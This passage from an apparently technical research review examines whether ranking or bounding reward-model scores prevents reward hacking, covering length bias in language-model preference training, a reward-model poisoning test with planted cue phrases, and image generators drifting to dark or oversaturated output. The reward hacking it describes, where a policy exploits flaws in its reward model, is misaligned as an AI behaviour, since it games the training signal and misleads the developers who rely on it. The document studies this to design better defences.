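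The QRPO policy in the main plot casts doubt on that explanation, because it showed little length bias even though its 0-or-1 rewards were about as coarse as preference labels. This policy is the best Llama model on Magpie-Air and was trained with a single reference response per prompt. The loss is another possible cause. The QRPO and REBEL losses are minimized at a finite target, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens. The experiment doesn't vary the loss and the reward separately, so it can't distinguish their effects.

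A flat trend also doesn't guarantee short responses. SimPO's responses were shorter than DPO's on average, but its length bias was just as strong. QRPO may combine a flat trend with long responses. Its Llama policy trained on UltraFeedback won 65.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons before the correction for length and 49.8% after it, while SimPO's win rate on the same data rose from 39.2% to 47.0%. The 16-point drop suggests that long answers raised the QRPO policy's win rate considerably, though the flat trend was found in a different QRPO policy.

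The group-rank studies provide less evidence on this point. Choi and colleagues do not report average lengths. Verbosity is one of GPT-5's five criteria, but a long response can lose on verbosity and still win on helpfulness and complexity. The printed sample responses from both methods are 96–99 words long, but they are weak evidence about the length of the other responses.

To control length on tasks with checkable answers, Niu and colleagues sort correct responses into bands by length, rank shorter bands first, and use the reward model only to order responses within each band. As expected, their policies used fewer tokens than those trained with any of the competing methods. Anyone who knows of a specific bias can correct the ranking for it in this way, but the rank transform alone would not have removed the bias.

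### An accuracy gain that a transform cannot produce

A poisoning test in an appendix by Balashankar and colleagues looks most like direct evidence that these transforms resist reward hacking. They planted a false cue in the data for training reward models by adding "Sure" to the start of preferred responses in the helpfulness data and "Sorry, I can't help you with that" in the harmlessness data. In the test data, they added the phrases to the rejected responses instead, so a reward model that had learned to rely on them would choose the wrong response. "Calibrated" reward models were more accurate on this test than uncalibrated ones, and Balashankar and colleagues concluded that calibration reduces reward hacking.

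A quantile transform cannot have caused this. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response scores higher, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. If $y^-$ has a higher raw score than $y^+$, its quantile is at least as high as that of $y^+$. The median shortcut can't help either, since raising positive scores to a positive power never changes their order. If the poisoned reward model scores "Sure" highest, no other response has a higher transformed score.

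A quantile can affect accuracy only through ties. Two responses get the same quantile when none of the stored responses scores between them. With 100 stored responses and a pair that scores like typical reference responses, this happens with probability 2/102, or about 2%. If a tie counts as half a correct answer, ties can move the accuracy by at most one percentage point.

A note at the end of the appendix in the paper's first version explains the result. It states that this calibration differs from the median-based one and "instead uses a pointwise loss". The published conference version omits the note, so the result looks like an effect of the transform. A pointwise loss trains a network to predict a value for each response separately, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores. The calibrated model in this test was therefore trained differently and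 could order responses differently.

A pointwise loss could plausibly reduce the network's reliance on the cue. If every preferred response starts with "Sure" and no rejected one does, a network trained on pairs can add 5 points for that word and give the preferred response a 99.3% chance of winning, which leaves little training signal for anything else. With a pointwise loss, two responses that both begin with "Sure" might have targets of 0.6 and 0.9. The word can't account for the difference, so the network has to use the rest of the text. But if the targets were 1 for all preferred responses and 0 for all rejected ones, the word would predict them perfectly, and the network could rely on it as before.

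The idea also fits Balashankar and colleagues' point elsewhere in the paper that hacking arises partly because developers train reward models on pairs of responses and then use them to score single ones. So they may well have found a useful way to train reward models, but the poisoning test does not support the claim that ranking the models' scores protects a policy. The test also involves no policy training, so it measures whether the reward model makes a particular mistake, not how far a policy would exploit it.

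### Following a run past its peak

An experiment can show whether limiting rewards prevents hacking only if some of its policies actually hack. Fu and colleagues' study of sigmoid rewards meets this condition and is the fullest comparison of bounded rewards among these five. Their PPO policy trained on raw scores won almost none of its comparisons with the policy it started from. That failure is so large that even a rough judge can tell whether a defence prevents it.

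The sigmoid reward delayed the decline over long PPO runs but did not prevent it. This is expected if the reward model also makes ordering errors, since capping the reward does not correct them. Results were mixed under GRPO, where z-scores already limit an outlier's advantage, and raw scores sometimes did as well as the sigmoid.

These runs don't test ranking, because a sigmoid keeps small differences between scores small. A rank-based reward spaces near-ties as widely as large gaps, so it could do worse on a reward model with many small biases, or better on one whose large gaps are mostly errors. The hedging experiment by Viswanathan and colleagues also followed policies until they got worse, but it didn't test a strict ranking either.

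A direct test would add two runs to a setup like Fu and colleagues' GRPO experiment. One would use standardised win rates within each group, to avoid GOPO's larger updates. The other would use quantiles against stored reference responses, without dividing by the group's standard deviation, so that the reward can level off. An independent judge would score every checkpoint, and the policies would be compared at equal KL divergence. Training would continue until the policy trained on z-scores of the raw rewards had clearly declined. If hacks gain mainly from extreme scores, the two new policies should decline at a higher KL divergence than the z-score policy. If hacks gain mainly from ranking first, the win-rate policy should decline at about the same KL divergence as the z-score policy.

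## Evidence from image generation with the reward model held fixed

The Pref-GRPO experiments include a comparison that the language studies lack. Wang and colleagues trained an image generator on a reward model's raw scores, and its images visibly deteriorated. They then trained it again on the same scores converted to win rates within each group.

### Dark and oversaturated images

All their runs started from FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator with 12 billion parameters. They used 5,000 training prompts, eight images per prompt, and Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image models. The type of hack depended on the reward model. With UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that scores an image against its prompt, scores rose throughout training while the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. With HPSv2, a scorer trained on human choices between images, scores also kept rising, but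 image quality collapsed around step 160, with severe oversaturation. In work by He and colleagues, FLUX.1-dev also hacked HPSv2, but by adding unnecessary or unwanted detail.

The benchmarks only partly reflect this damage. Training on HPSv2 lowered the UniGenBench score from 61.30 to 58.77 and the GenEval score from 62.92 to 59.31. UniGenBench uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether images generated from 600 prompts contain each requested detail. But the HPSv2-trained model scored higher than the untrained one on PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor, which Wang and colleagues use as independent measures of image quality. Training on UnifiedReward improved every overall score, even though the images drifted darker.

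### The same scores, raw and ranked

For the controlled test, Wang and colleagues calculated the win rates from UnifiedReward scores. The full Pref-GRPO method also replaces the reward model with UnifiedReward-Think, which compares two images and generates reasoning before choosing one.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
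| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 3.04 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward, raw scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward, win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 3.20 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Separate pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 3.26 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Ranking alone added 0.70 points on UniGenBench and 0.85 on GenEval, and changing the judge added another 5.14 and 2.40. Pref-GRPO's largest gains over raw scores were in writing text inside images (34.44 to 47.13) and logical reasoning (32.05 to 44.09). A judge that interprets prompts more accurately would produce gains like these, but just keeping images from turning dark probably would not. The new judge may also have made fewer ordering errors.

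Wang and colleagues report that using win rates substantially reduced the drift toward dark images, and conclude that the relative objective is the key stabilising factor. Their evidence is mainly a set of example images. The scores in the table can't confirm the reduction, because they didn't reflect the drift in the raw-score run either. A plot of average brightness during training would have been much stronger evidence.

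The ranked run finished with a higher UnifiedReward score than the raw-score run, 3.20 against 3.14, so weaker optimisation of the reward doesn't explain the difference between them. Its gain in proxy reward was 60% larger, while its gains on the other five measures were only 7–30% larger. It could have moved further along the same curve of quality against proxy reward, with diminishing returns, but its images should then have been darker too, and the examples suggest they were lighter.

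The two runs should have had updates of similar size, because standard GRPO rescales both kinds of reward. But Wang and colleagues do not report the KL weight, the total number of steps, or how far each policy had moved from FLUX.1-dev. Without those distances, we can only assume that the two runs were optimised equally. *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter comparison for other training methods, matching them on the reward being optimised and then comparing them on twelve other metrics.

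If ranking did reduce the drift, it must have done so by changing the spacing between scores, because the larger variance that Wang and colleagues credit cancels out. Ranking would help more if dark images often scored far above the rest of their group than if they scored consistently but only slightly higher. The example images don't show which is the case, but the score gaps between dark and normal images would.

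Wang and colleagues report no run on win rates derived from HPSv2 scores, which would have been a better test because the hacking with HPSv2 was more severe. Their full method, Pref-GRPO, avoided oversaturation, but it used a different judge. Adding CLIPScore to HPSv2 as a second raw score reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. Adding CLIPScore to Pref-GRPO raised the UniGenBench score from 69.46 to 70.02 and slightly lowered the image-quality scores, with no obvious hacking.

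### How much runs differ by chance

Wang and colleagues report one result per method, with no repeated runs or error bars. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) later trained another open image model, SD3.5-Medium, many times with different random seeds. Their GenEval results imply a standard deviation of about 0.5 points between runs with the same reward. If FLUX.1-dev had the same spread, two single runs with identical rewards would differ by 0.85 points or more about one time in four.

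Runs with the same reward differ far more in some settings. In a pilot with a weak KL penalty and few images per step, two such runs beat the starting model on 17.8% and 78.8% of prompts, as judged by HPSv2.1, an updated version of HPSv2. Comparisons based on few seeds can also be misleading. In the main experiment, one reward led another by 1.1 points with three seeds and by 11.4 points with sixteen.

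### Flipping one comparison in ten

Wang and colleagues also tested Pref-GRPO with an unreliable judge by reversing each comparison at random with probability 0.1. UniGenBench fell from 69.46 to 67.92 and GenEval from 70.53 to 70.12, both still above the raw-score runs. They conclude that the method is robust to moderate noise, which is fair, but random noise is the easiest kind of error for a win rate to absorb. If an image's original win rate is $W$, its average win rate after the flips is

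$$0.9\,W + 0.1\,(1 - W) = 0.1 + 0.8\,W.$$

The images keep the same order on average, and dividing by the standard deviation restores most of the lost spread. In a group of eight without ties, the average advantages keep about 92% of their original size. The rest of the effect is random noise, which largely cancels out over many groups.

A judge that errs in one direction can do much more harm than one that errs at random at the same rate. Suppose half the images in each group are dark and darkness has nothing to do with quality. The judge again gets 10% of comparisons wrong, but always by favouring a dark image over a normal one. The dark images then win 60% of their comparisons on average, and the normal ones win 40%. Random errors would produce no gap on average, but this gap is about 0.6 standard deviations of the win rates and pushes the policy towards dark images at every step.

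A consistent bias is mostly harmless if the policy can't exploit it. Pairwise judges often favour the first image they see, and Chang and colleagues note that the released Pref-GRPO code shows each pair in only one order. When they used this procedure with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, the first image won 62.5% of comparisons, and the average reward fell from 0.625 for the first image in a group to 0.376 for the last. But an image's place in the group is unrelated to its content, so the policy can't exploit this bias by making a particular kind of image. The bias acts as noise, unlike a preference for dark images, which the policy can learn to produce.

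Such noise can still be large. *Think Before You Score* (2026) reports that another judge, Qwen3.5-9B, contradicted itself on 54.7% of pairs when the two images were swapped. The paper instead uses scores for single images to train image models, partly because of this inconsistency and partly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group size.

### Later experiments with ranked rewards

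Chang and colleagues also compared raw UnifiedReward scores with the released Pref-GRPO reward, using eight runs of 200 steps for each. Apart from GenEval, the figures show how often a scorer preferred the trained model's image to the starting model's:

| Measure | Raw UnifiedReward scores | Pref-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1, main test prompts | 57.4% | 58.5% |
| HPSv2.1, new prompts | 55.1% | 56.9% |
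| PickScore, new prompts | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| ImageReward, new prompts | 58.7% | 59.6% |
| GenEval score | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| VQAScore | 51.5% | 50.7% |

The 1.1-point difference in the first row has a standard error of about 2.9, so the experiment shows no clear benefit even from combining ranking with a pairwise judge. But the runs were fairly short and used a KL weight of 0.4, ten times that in the public Flow-GRPO settings, so the policy trained on raw scores may not have begun to hack. In that case, ranking would have had little hacking to prevent.

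A small diagnostic comes closer to isolating the transform's effect. Chang and colleagues trained for 80 steps on HPSv2.1 scores with the weaker KL weight of 0.04 and only 64 images per step. With raw scores, the average HPSv2.1 score on test images fell by 3.3 points, on a scale where the starting model scores about 30. With ranked scores, it rose by 0.4, which was not clearly different from zero. The raw-score policy scored worse on the reward it was trained on, so its decline wasn't reward hacking. Chang and colleagues attribute the drop to drift caused by too few images per step, and training on random rewards lowered the score even further, by 5.1 points.

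Ranking may have made that training run more stable, but so did changes that did not alter the reward. With raw scores, calculating the KL penalty exactly gave a rise of 0.2, and raising the penalty's weight to 0.4 gave a rise of 0.7. These results, each from one seed, suggest that some of ranking's benefit in image training could come from steadier optimisation, which is useful but would not stop a policy from exploiting the reward model.

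Other runs kept a rank-based reward and improved the ranking behind it. In one set, Qwen3-VL-8B rated each image alone, and Chang and colleagues converted the ratings to ranks. In another, Qwen3-VL-8B compared every pair of images in both orders, and each image's reward was its share of wins. Over sixteen runs each, the HPSv2.1 win rate against the starting model was 56.2% with the single-image ratings and 66.4% with the comparisons, and the GenEval scores were 68.0 and 69.1. As in the Pref-GRPO test, ranking the images correctly mattered more than the choice to use ranks.

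Researchers have also begun to use win rates for video. Han, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AesRM*, applied Pref-GRPO to the video model Wan2.2 with a judge trained on experts' comparisons, and report more attractive videos. That result concerns the judge's quality and doesn't isolate the effect of ranking. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*, found that scores within a group become more similar as training continues. A ranked reward would therefore depend more on near-ties later in a run, when hacking is also most likely.

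Chang and colleagues found no hacking after 600 steps in longer runs with pairwise rewards. Colour saturation stayed within 1.4% of the starting model's, and diversity was 94% of its original level. However, they stopped the raw-score runs at 200 steps, so the two can't be compared at 600. In *DiT-Reward* (2026), Flow-GRPO policies trained on raw scores from two reward models showed visible hacking only around step 1,020, compared with step 160 for HPSv2 in the Pref-GRPO experiments. Because the onset varies so much, the lack of hacking at 600 steps could be due to a strong KL penalty or to hacking that develops slowly, rather than to the use of rankings.

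Chang and colleagues also ran Pref-GRPO for 1,000 steps with the weaker KL weight of 0.04 and 1,152 images per step. Averaged over three seeds, the GenEval score was 70.4, compared with 67.0 for the starting model and 68.8 after training on raw PickScore scores. The policy still followed prompts better than it did before training, but its advantage over PickScore training can't be attributed to ranking because PickScore is a different reward model.
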